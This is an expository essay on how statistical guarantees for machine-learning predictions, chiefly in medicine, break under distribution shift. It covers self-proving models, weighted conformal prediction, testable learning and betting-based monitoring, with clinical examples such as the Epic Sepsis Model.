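An accuracy of 95% is an average, so a patient can't tell from it whether today's reading is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to prove each answer to a verifier. The verifier is a program that people write by hand for one kind of question and prove to be sound.

Amit and colleagues trained such a model to compute greatest common divisors. Suppose the model answers 6 for 84 and 30. It can prove this by also supplying the multipliers −1 and 3. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must divide that sum, so none can be larger than 6.

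Soundness holds for every question and every model, including one built to deceive. A model's success rate at proving its answers is only an average over some distribution of questions. The model may fail more often on unfamiliar questions, but the verifier will still reject wrong answers with high probability.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. It can imitate records of successful proofs, or it can attempt proofs itself and learn from those the verifier accepts. The second method works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. In their view, the now common practice of rewarding language models for verifiably correct answers implements this method.

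Other researchers also train the verifier, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), or use a language model as the verifier. Soundness then no longer holds automatically. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model near the limit of its competence may reject valid arguments or miss flawed ones. The paper therefore measures how well the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, and does not claim formal soundness.

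A self-proving model needs questions whose answers someone can check when the model gives them. Under Amit and colleagues' definition, the question determines which answers are correct. Suppose two patients have identical records, but one will relapse within a year and the other won't. If the model answers "relapse" for both, the verifier receives the same record and answer each time, so it has no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other. A 60% forecast doesn't help, because neither outcome would show that it was right. A hospital could wait a year to see who relapsed, but by then it would no longer need the forecast.

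The company can still prove that it calculated one patient's forecast correctly from stated premises. For example, it can prove that a 15.4% chance of disease follows from a 1% prevalence and the test's error rates. To check the prevalence and the error rates, the hospital has to go back to sampling patients.

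## How guarantees fail when the data distribution changes

A company's accuracy figure, a conformal prediction set and a hospital's estimate of its own error rate are all calculated from past patients' data. If next year's patients follow a different distribution, the theorem behind each is still true, but its assumption that the distribution stays the same is false, so the stated accuracy, coverage or error rate can be badly wrong.

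*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which prediction sets for chronic kidney disease had a target coverage of 90% but covered only 22% to 25% of cases in a database of patients from elsewhere. Coverage was as high as 97% on data like those used for calibration. For nearly all of the new patients, two of the models produced sets containing only one answer, so a doctor would have seen predictions that looked certain but were wrong about three times in four.

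A model can lose coverage even if it works as well as before for each kind of patient. Suppose a hospital's prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients under 65 and 70% of older ones. If 80% of patients are under 65, overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%. If the hospital then opens a geriatric ward and only 30% of its patients are under 65, overall coverage falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 77.5%.

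### Four kinds of change

The geriatric ward is an example of covariate shift. The distribution of the inputs $X$, here patients' records, changes, but the probability of each outcome $Y$ given the input does not. Something similar happened when COVID-19 reached American hospitals in 2020. They cancelled elective surgery, and their remaining patients were sicker on average. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts per day rose by 43%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether a given record still implied the same risk of sepsis.

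A change in base rates, by contrast, makes the disease more or less common without changing what sick patients' records or healthy patients' records look like. It changes the probability of disease given the record. For example, a rise in prevalence from 1% to 5% raised a flagged patient's risk from 15.4% to 48.6%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled a set of test images to change the mix of diagnoses. The prediction sets met their coverage target on the original mix but not on the new one, because coverage differed between diagnoses.

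If a hospital knows the new mix of diagnoses, it can weight its calibration cases to match. It can also calibrate each diagnosis separately, which guarantees coverage for any mix. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026) calibrated each skin-lesion diagnosis separately, but average coverage still fell from 90.4% to 84.2% on images from other devices. A new mix can't explain that drop, so the same condition probably looked different in the new images.

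The link between input and outcome can also change. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) followed patients at five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Mortality among patients with sepsis from COVID-19 fell from 33.4% to 14.9%, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. By the end, a model that had learned in early 2020 to give the COVID-19 patients a 33% risk of death would have predicted more than twice their actual risk. Whether such a change counts as covariate shift depends on what the record contains. If vaccination caused part of the fall and the record includes vaccination, that part is covariate shift.

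Finally, people may change the outcomes by acting on the predictions. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. Doctors don't offer patients below 10% a machine that oxygenates the blood, so the patient goes without it and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. Conversely, if doctors prevent a predicted drop in blood pressure, the warning looks like a false alarm.

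Lasting calibration can even be a bad sign for a model that is supposed to change treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of death for a group of patients, and 40% of similar patients died before the hospital began using it. If the forecast is still calibrated afterwards, 40% still die, so acting on it hasn't reduced the group's death rate.

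### The same robot with larger movements

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect of covariate shift alone. They used a published model that predicts the next camera frame from two earlier frames and the robot's movements. Their data were 192 steps from 15 recordings of a real robot arm picking up, pushing and folding things. The score for each step was the difference between the numerical features of the predicted next frame and those of the actual one.

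Larger movements were harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.80 between the size of a movement and the score. Mittal and Gupta ranked the steps by size, from $g=-1$ for the smallest movement to $g=1$ for the largest. They then sampled calibration steps with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda g}$, which favours small movements, and test steps with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda g}$, which favours large ones. At the strongest setting, $\lambda=1.5$, the largest movements were about 20 times as likely in the test data as in the calibration data.

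Each setting had 50 trials, each with a new draw of 500 calibration steps and 10,000 test steps. With no shift, prediction sets with a 90% target covered 90.2% of the test steps. As $\lambda$ rose to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, coverage fell to 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0%. The model stayed the same throughout, as did the physics, since every step came from the same recordings.

### Weighting the calibration data

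Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of the inputs in the old and new data, and give each calibration case the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

In the hospital with the new geriatric ward, a patient under 65 gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and an older patient gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5.

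The ordinary proof of coverage relies on the new patient's score being equally likely to have any rank. To see what happens under covariate shift, suppose someone shuffles the $n$ calibration records together with the new patient's and forgets which is which. Write $f(y\mid x)$ for the probability of outcome $y$ given input $x$. If patient $i$ is the new one, the density of all the data is

$$q(x_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p(x_j)\prod_{j}f(y_j\mid x_j)=w(x_i)\prod_{j}p(x_j)f(y_j\mid x_j).$$

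The product on the right is the same whichever patient is new. The probability that it is patient $i$ is therefore

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}w(x_j)}.$$

So the new score is a random draw from all $n+1$ scores, with these probabilities instead of equal ones. The threshold should be the smallest calibration score for which the calibration scores up to and including it have at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. The total includes the new patient's weight, but the share doesn't, because the new patient's score is unknown. The coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$. If all the calibration scores together have less than $1-\alpha$ of the total weight, the threshold is infinite.

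Suppose the hospital has calibration data from 80 patients under 65 and 20 older ones, and the new patient is over 65. The total weight is 80 × 0.375 + 20 × 3.5 + 3.5 = 103.5, and 90% of that is 93.15. The calibration scores have a total weight of 100, so those above the threshold can weigh at most 6.85. Each older patient's score weighs 3.5, so at most one can lie above the new threshold, compared with about six above the old one.

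A hospital that doesn't know the densities can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. In an equal mixture of the two, seven of every nine records of older patients are new, so the odds are 7 to 2 and the weight is 3.5. The hospital can do this before any outcomes are known, because it needs the new patients' records but not their diagnoses. Mittal and Gupta estimated their weights this way, and coverage returned to about 91% at the strongest setting.

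### The cost of wrong weights and of right ones

Estimated weights will be slightly wrong. Let $Q$ be the true distribution of the new data and $\hat Q$ the distribution for which the estimated weights would be exactly right. If the weights come from data separate from the calibration data, then

$$P(\text{the set contains the truth})\ge 1-\alpha-\mathrm{TV}(Q,\hat Q).$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The same measure was used to compare artificial and real scans. Suppose the hospital thinks that 65% of its new patients are over 65, when the true share is 70%, but is right about everything else. The distance is 0.05, so a 90% target still guarantees 85%.

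The proof is short. If $\hat Q$ were the true distribution, the coverage would be at least $1-\alpha$. For any given calibration set, "the prediction set contains the truth" is a single event, so replacing $\hat Q$ with $Q$ lowers its probability by at most the total variation distance between them. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) had already proved essentially the same bound, expressed as half the average error in the weights.

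The table gives the robot results for estimated weights. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted ones.

| Strength of shift, λ | Distance between old and new data | Coverage without weights | Coverage with weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
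| 0.5 | 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Ordinary calibration amounts to giving every case the same weight, so at the strongest setting the bound guarantees only 90 − 63.7 = 26.3% coverage. With the estimated weights, the distance was at most 0.9%, so the guaranteed coverage was at least 89.1%.

The effective sample size fell from 500 to 73 because a few large movements had most of the total weight. The prediction sets became about 8% wider, and coverage varied more from one calibration sample to the next. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size to 125, but it also increased the distance from the true distribution to 18.7%, and coverage fell to 83.8%.

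Mittal and Gupta could calculate these distances because they had chosen both distributions. Their classifier also had exactly the right mathematical form, which is a best case. A hospital would have to estimate the distance or bound it through the classifier's error. When Mittal and Gupta used the classifier's error, they could guarantee only 66.5% coverage at the strongest setting, although actual coverage was 90.9%.

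A hospital that wants a guarantee for its own threshold must again aim for a higher level, as described in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026). The paper also warns against bounds that depend on the largest weight. If one rare group has a weight of 21 and everyone else has a weight of about 1, such a bound is as loose as if the whole calibration set were 21 times smaller.

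### The premise that weighting leaves in place

The derivation used the same $f(y\mid x)$ for the old and the new data. If the robot's gripper had worn out between calibration and deployment, the same movement would have had a different result. The weights depend only on the inputs, so they would not have changed, and the coverage guarantee would no longer hold. Weighting also requires every kind of new input to be possible in the old data. If the hospital has never calibrated on children, no weighting of its existing data can correct for their absence.

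Weighting often fails to restore coverage on real medical data. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026) tested prediction sets for subtypes of pancreatic cancer on patients from another study. The target was 95%, but the sets covered 84.7% of patients both with and without weighting. Either the estimated weights were poor or something besides the inputs had changed.

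Mittal and Gupta checked part of their argument in Lean, for distributions with finitely many possible values. The checked part includes the formula that bounds the error in the weights in terms of the classifier's error, the weight formula for a robot that chooses its movements differently in the same situation, and the arithmetic that combines these results into a coverage bound. They took the guarantee for weighted conformal prediction from the 2019 paper as an explicit premise, without proving it in Lean. Similarly, the Lean proofs in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) assume, as a named hypothesis, that cases remain exchangeable after a selection step.

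### Averages over many hospitals

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied prediction sets for whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. It used 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals and 58,879 from six units of a single hospital, always calibrating and testing on different sites. Because some patients' records lack measurements that others have, it set separate thresholds for patients with and without one chosen measurement.

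When the test patients were pooled, separate thresholds reduced the largest gap between any group's coverage and the 90% target by a median of 1.9 percentage points across six combinations of data and model. But when the 82 hospitals were evaluated separately, the improvement shrank for all three models, and one model did worse with separate thresholds than with a single threshold. One reason is that errors cancel out in pooled data. If coverage is 80% at one hospital and 100% at another of the same size, the pooled coverage is 90%, even though each hospital is 10 percentage points off the target.

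The most direct remedy is to recalibrate at each hospital. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) recalibrated a model on 1,000 labelled images from a new source, and coverage on another 1,000 was 90.2%, against a target of 90%. Recalibration works for any change that has already happened, including a change in the link between input and outcome, but someone has to label the new cases, and the guarantee lasts only until the next change.

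### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The developer, Epic Systems, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

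The two figures also measured different things, although people often cite this as a case of distribution shift. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that isn't clinically meaningful. No theorem supported Epic's figure, but a confidence interval would not have helped, because it would have been for the wrong quantity.

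The mix of patients also seems to have affected the model's performance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same visits. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the revised model, so its claims were roughly right this time.

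Even when a model has a good AUC, hospitals may need different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally.

The definition of sepsis also affects the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the revised model on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system, using three standard definitions. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

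## Which distributional assumptions can be tested

Researchers learned how poorly the first Epic model worked at Michigan only by comparing its scores with outcomes after it was already in use. It would be better to test a guarantee's distributional assumption first and rely on the guarantee only if the test accepts. This is possible for some assumptions, though usually not by checking the assumption itself.

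### Why no test can confirm a bell curve

Suppose a theorem assumes that patients' measurements follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. Someone draws ten billion values from a Gaussian, stores them in a file, and then produces data by picking entries from the file at random. In total variation distance, this new distribution is as far from a Gaussian as possible, because all its probability lies on a finite list of values to which a Gaussian gives probability zero.

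But a sample of 1,000 entries has only about a 0.005% chance of containing a repeat, and without a repeat it is a sample of 1,000 independent Gaussian draws. Any test that accepts real Gaussian data 95% of the time therefore accepts data from a typical file almost as often. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the file could always be larger.

If a record can take only finitely many values, a test exists but may need an impractical amount of data. Checking that all combinations of 100 yes-or-no features are equally likely requires on the order of $2^{50}$ records, about a quadrillion.

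### Testing only what the proof uses

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) avoid this problem in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*. They consider programs that learn a rule from a class $H$, such as rules that flag a patient when a weighted sum of $n$ measurements exceeds a threshold. The labels may be wrong in any way, so the aim is an error rate within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best rule in $H$. If the measurements are Gaussian, known algorithms achieve this in time polynomial in $n$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$. Without an assumption about their distribution, every known algorithm takes roughly exponential time.

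Their proposal, now called testable learning, pairs the learner with a tester that examines the data. The pair has to meet two conditions:

- Composability: whatever distribution the data come from, if the tester accepts with probability at least 1/4, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner outputs a rule $h$ with $L(h)\le\min_{h'\in H}L(h')+\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if the measurements do follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.

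Repeating the test can bring the two probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as one likes. The definition needs both completeness and composability, because a tester could satisfy the first by always accepting and the second by always rejecting. With both conditions, the guarantee also covers measurements that aren't Gaussian. In that case, the hospital gets either a rejection or a rule that is nearly the best anyway.

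For threshold rules, the argument has four steps:

1. The tester averages the measurements, their squares, their products and higher powers up to some fixed degree, and compares these moments with the Gaussian values. A standard Gaussian measurement has mean 0, mean square 1 and mean fourth power 3. Data that are +1 and −1 equally often match the first two but have a mean fourth power of 1, so the tester would reject them.
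2. If the moments match closely enough, every weighted sum of the measurements behaves well in two respects. Few patients have extreme values, and few fall in any narrow band.
3. These two properties are enough to approximate every threshold rule by a polynomial of low degree, with a small average error over patients.
4. The learner fits such a polynomial to the labels, and its error rate is then close to that of the best threshold rule.

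The file of ten billion values passes this test, as it should, because the learner also succeeds on data from the file. The tester only has to check the few properties of Gaussian data that the proof uses, not that the data are Gaussian.

Later work reduced the running time to about $n^{1/\varepsilon^2}$, which matches the best known learner without a tester. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the exponent is about 100, so the algorithm shows what is possible in theory but is too slow to use in practice.

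For some classes of rules, learning takes much longer if the Gaussian assumption must also be tested. If a rule may flag patients whose measurements lie in any convex region, learning under the assumption takes time of roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester and learner together need time exponential in $n$. The tester can't distinguish the file from a real Gaussian, so it can't warn the learner that the assumption is false. With many measurements per patient, a convex region can contain almost any selection of the file's points and exclude the rest, so a learner that has seen a small part of the file can't predict the labels of the others.

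Checking the learned rule on fresh patients can't replace testing the distributional assumption. If the rule errs on 25% of them, the hospital doesn't know whether the assumption failed and another rule errs on only 1%, or whether every rule errs on at least 24%.

### New patients without diagnoses

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan still assume that training data and future data come from the same distribution. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) give the learner labelled records from one source and unlabelled records from another. If the learner accepts, its rule must have a low error rate on data from the second source. The learner must accept if both sets of records follow the same distribution.

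One method can be illustrated with a disease that patients have exactly when a protein level is at or below an unknown threshold. Suppose the highest level in a sick training patient is 3.9 and the lowest in a healthy one is 4.1. Every threshold in between fits the training data, and these thresholds give different diagnoses only for patients with levels between 3.9 and 4.1. If 1% of a new hospital's patients fall in that range, any of these thresholds misdiagnoses at most 1% of the hospital's patients, however much the two hospitals' patients differ otherwise. If 40% fall in that range, the learner rejects.

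This reasoning requires the same threshold to separate sick from healthy at both hospitals. When no rule is perfect in both places, the relevant quantity is $\lambda$, the smallest total of training error and deployment error that a single rule in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that any method of this kind must allow an error that grows in proportion to $\lambda$. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a standard bound that separates what one can measure from what one can't:

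$$\text{deployment error}\le\text{training error}+\text{discrepancy}+\lambda.$$

The discrepancy is the largest increase, from the old records to the new ones, in how often the learned rule disagrees with any other rule in the class. Estimating it requires no diagnoses, but $\lambda$ depends on the new patients' diagnoses, and in general nobody can estimate it without them. With a training error of 3%, a discrepancy of 4% and a $\lambda$ of 8%, the bound is 15%. Stavropoulos shows that a different training objective removes the training error term, which would leave about 12%, including the 8% from $\lambda$, if the discrepancy stayed the same.

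Mortality from COVID-19 sepsis fell by more than half, but apart from the outcomes, patients' records may have looked much the same throughout. To the extent that they did, nobody could have detected the fall from records without outcomes, however many they had.

### Labels that might be coin tosses

An assumption may also concern errors in the labels. Suppose each recorded diagnosis is wrong with some probability, which may vary from patient to patient but stays below a fixed limit under 1/2. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives a fast tester and learner for this case when the rules are threshold rules and the measurements are Gaussian. When the tester accepts, it also certifies that the learned rule is nearly the best.

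If every label is wrong with probability exactly 1/2, learning is trivial, because the labels are coin tosses and every rule is wrong half the time. But a tester has to accept such data, and it may accept data only if no rule in the class does noticeably better than the learner's. Goel and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can meet both requirements, because some data with a real pattern look like coin tosses to every fast algorithm. Similarly, patients can all appear to have a 50% risk of relapse even when it is already determined which of them will relapse.

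### Limited observers and a third answer

Two groups in 2026 extended the idea of testing only what matters. Total variation distance compares the probabilities of every possible event, including events that nobody would ever check. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, replace it with a distance that only a limited class $F$ of yes-or-no questions can detect:

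$$d_F(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in F}\big|E_P[f]-E_Q[f]\big|.$$

In one of their examples, a researcher has the features of patients with a certain disease and wants to know whether a simple rule picks out a group that is overrepresented among them. With 100 yes-or-no features and at most three per rule, there are at most about 41 million rules. By the formula for many candidate programs, 106,000 patients are enough to estimate the fraction that satisfies each rule to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, whereas the unrestricted test needed a quadrillion. Bun and colleagues also prove that every testable learner yields a test of this limited kind, so such a learner can exist only where a limited test does.

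*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to checking a finished model. Suppose a hospital can query a model about invented patients and wants to know whether it is monotone, so that adding a risk factor never turns "flag" into "clear". An ordinary tester has to accept a monotone model and reject one that differs from every monotone rule on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of patients. Chen and colleagues add a third answer, "abstain". If the patients follow the assumed distribution, the tester must not abstain. Otherwise it may abstain, but it still must not give a wrong answer. These requirements must all hold with probability at least 3/4.

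The number of queries this takes depends on the property. For a model that flags patients exactly when every condition on some list holds, a tester that may abstain needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries, about as few as one that simply assumes the distribution. A tester that makes no assumption needs about $n^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of features. For monotone models, about $\sqrt n$ queries are enough if all combinations of features are equally likely, but a tester that may abstain needs at least about $2^{n^{1/4}}$ because it must detect when that assumption is false.

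In a companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), Chen and colleagues study how to test whether labels follow any threshold rule. For $n$ standard Gaussian measurements, the best test needs about $\sqrt n$ labelled samples. If the measurements may be slightly correlated, every test needs at least about $n^{2/3}$. For a million measurements, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 samples instead of 1,000. The researchers had expected a test for one Gaussian to work for a nearly identical one.

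### Betting against a coverage claim

A hospital that eventually learns its patients' diagnoses can keep testing a guarantee while it uses it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe tests in the form of a game. Suppose the claim is that prediction sets contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time. The hospital starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the claim on each patient. Let $m$ be 1 if the set misses the diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't. The bet multiplies the wealth by

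$$1+2(m-0.1),$$

which is 2.8 for a miss and 0.8 for a hit. If misses have a probability of 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If misses are rarer, the hospital loses on average.

Suppose the claim is true and the hospital stops betting once its wealth reaches 20. Since no bet has a positive expected gain, its expected wealth never exceeds 1. If the probability of having reached 20 is $p$, the expected wealth is at least $20p$, so $p$ is at most 1/20. This is a case of Ville's inequality. For wealth $W_t$ that starts at 1, never becomes negative and is never expected to grow,

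$$P\big(W_t\ge 1/\alpha\text{ for some }t\big)\le\alpha.$$

The hospital can therefore raise an alarm at 20, and the probability of ever raising a false one is at most 5%, even if it checks after every patient for years. Recomputing an ordinary confidence interval after each case gives no such protection. The guarantee holds as long as the chance of a miss, given all earlier outcomes, never exceeds 10%, so the patients needn't be i.i.d.

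Now suppose coverage has fallen to 55%, as it did for the robot with larger movements. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.45\ln 2.8+0.55\ln 0.8\approx0.34$$

per outcome. Since $\ln 20\approx3.00$, the wealth reaches 20 after about nine outcomes. Three misses at the very start would be enough, because $2.8^3\approx22$.

Smaller falls in coverage take much longer to detect. At 85% coverage, this bet gains on average, but only because of rare runs with many misses. The logarithm of the wealth falls on average, so the wealth usually shrinks towards zero. With a more cautious bet, which multiplies the wealth by 1.5 for a miss and 0.944 for a hit, the logarithm rises on average, but the wealth takes about 245 outcomes to reach 20. A hospital that doesn't know how far coverage might fall can split its initial wealth among several bets, because the combined bet is still fair. In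 an experiment in *Available Guardrails* (2026), monitoring detected a 2.5% shift in the link between inputs and outcomes within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

The threshold the hospital sets by conformal prediction might cover less than 90% of patients from the start, which could trigger an alarm even though nothing has changed. If the hospital instead uses the higher threshold that guarantees 90% coverage with 97.5% confidence for i.i.d. patients, the chance of ever getting an alarm when nothing has changed is at most 2.5% + 5% = 7.5%. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) handles a similar problem by making each bet slightly unfavourable, to allow for error in the reference data.

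*Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that one can also bet against exchangeability itself. The hospital ranks each new score among all the earlier ones and bets, for example, on unusually high ranks. If the patients are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely whatever the earlier ranks were, so these bets are fair too.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses bets to check certificates that come from a model. The laboratory's certificate put the chance of losing a queued sample at 12% or less. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.67 for each lost sample and by 0.91 for each tested one is fair at 12%. If the true chance is 20%, wealth reaches 20 times its starting value after about 116 samples, even though average waiting times haven't changed.

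### When the monitor's own assumption fails

In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the premise of a false-alarm bound is false. They monitored models that forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use, by betting on whether the errors were exchangeable. A new forecast starts at every step, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values, and one unusual value affects many errors in a row.

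A simulation isolated the effect of shared outcomes by using forecasts that were correct by design. When each forecast had fresh outcomes, the monitor raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, in line with the 5% limit. When consecutive forecasts shared outcomes, it raised one in 58 or 59 of 60. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee. On real data, the standard form of the test raised an alarm in all 180 runs.

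A hospital could easily make the same mistake. If a misdiagnosed patient stays for three days and someone enters the miss each day, the wealth goes from 1 to 22 and a single patient triggers an alarm.

These alarms weren't wrong about exchangeability, which really had failed. They were wrong about the thing that the operators cared about, namely whether the model had got worse. False alarms also had a cost, because the automatic responses to them sometimes damaged the forecasts. Han and colleagues found a problem in the other direction as well. A model that keeps adapting can absorb a lasting change so quickly that its own errors no longer reveal it, while the errors of a frozen copy still do. (Freezing also stops a forecaster from passing a test by adjusting to its past results.)

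### Sorting the assumptions

The tests differ in what data they need, and so in how early they can reveal a problem.

| What could reveal a failure | Assumptions | How |
|---|---|---|
| Records without outcomes | New records follow the old distribution; the measurements are close enough to Gaussian for the learner; calibration data include every kind of new patient | Compare moments, or train a classifier to tell old records from new ones |
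| Observed outcomes | A given record implies the same risk as before; prediction sets cover 90% | Bet against the claim |
| Nothing available before the decision | The risk has not changed since the latest known outcomes; no common influence has shifted all the data | Wait, or find a separate source of data |

Some assumptions fall between two rows. For example, a hospital can see at once what share of patients a test flags, but it can't tell from that share whether the prevalence or the test's specificity has changed. An assumption can also move between rows, depending on how soon the outcome is known. A laboratory may confirm pneumonia within two days, whereas a hospital that forecasts relapse within a year must wait most of that year to check the forecast.

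Shared influences are the least obvious problem. Hennig (2021), in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*, considers Gaussian measurements with the same positive correlation between every pair. Suppose individual blood pressures have a standard deviation of 10 and the correlation is 0.04, perhaps because one faulty instrument adds the same unknown error to every reading. The average of 10,000 independent readings would have a standard deviation of 0.1. With the correlation, it is about 2, and measuring more patients would barely reduce it. The shared error shifts the average by an unknown amount, but the readings otherwise look exactly like independent ones with a slightly smaller spread. No test on these readings alone can therefore detect the correlation, though comparing them with readings from a second instrument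 could.

Similarly, when a coin toss chooses one of two hospitals to supply all the records, those records are i.i.d. whichever hospital is chosen, so they can't be used to detect that the other hospital has a different error rate. More generally, *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (2022) finds that tests assuming no structure in the data can tell i.i.d. from merely exchangeable data only if the sample contains exact duplicates.

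### Whether the regress is harmful

Each of these tests makes an assumption about its own data, so it may seem that testing has gained nothing. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester assumes that its records are i.i.d. The test for distribution shift assumes that the unlabelled records are a fair sample of the new patients. The betting test assumes that the hospital's recorded outcomes are the ones the claim is about, but doctors may confirm diagnoses mainly for their sickest patients. Someone could test these assumptions too, but each new test would also assume something about its own sample.

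Theory supports this argument. *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2009) shows that no test can detect dependence in general, only narrowly specified kinds. Yao (2026), in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable*, considers two yes-or-no signals that a hospital might record every day, and assumes that their probabilities never change over time and that long-run averages settle down. Even then, no test can decide, as the records grow, whether the two signals are independent. Any test that eventually detects every dependence will, for some independent pair, report dependence with a probability near 1/2 or higher at infinitely many record lengths. The proof uses independent signals that alternate between 0 and 1 and slip so rarely that they can seem to move together over the whole record. Under the same two assumptions, it is possible to test whether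 a single signal is i.i.d., but the hospital would have to take those assumptions on trust.

Still, a regress is a problem only if each new assumption is as doubtful as the one it replaces, and often it is less doubtful. Testable learning assumes only that the data are i.i.d., which is strictly weaker than assuming they are also Gaussian. Goel and colleagues' certificate doesn't need even the i.i.d. assumption. If their tester accepts, the rule is nearly the best for the given dataset, however the data arose. Without the i.i.d. assumption, though, the certificate covers only the patients in that dataset.

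Sometimes the hospital can make the last assumption true. Suppose it has 200 patients a day, uses a random number generator to pick one in twenty, and confirms the diagnosis of every patient picked, whatever the record contains. The audited patients are then a random sample of its patients by design. The hospital still has to assume that the generator works and that nobody drops inconvenient cases, but both are much easier to check than a claim about the distribution of disease. With ten confirmed diagnoses a day, it would typically notice a fall in coverage to 55% about a day after the results started coming in.

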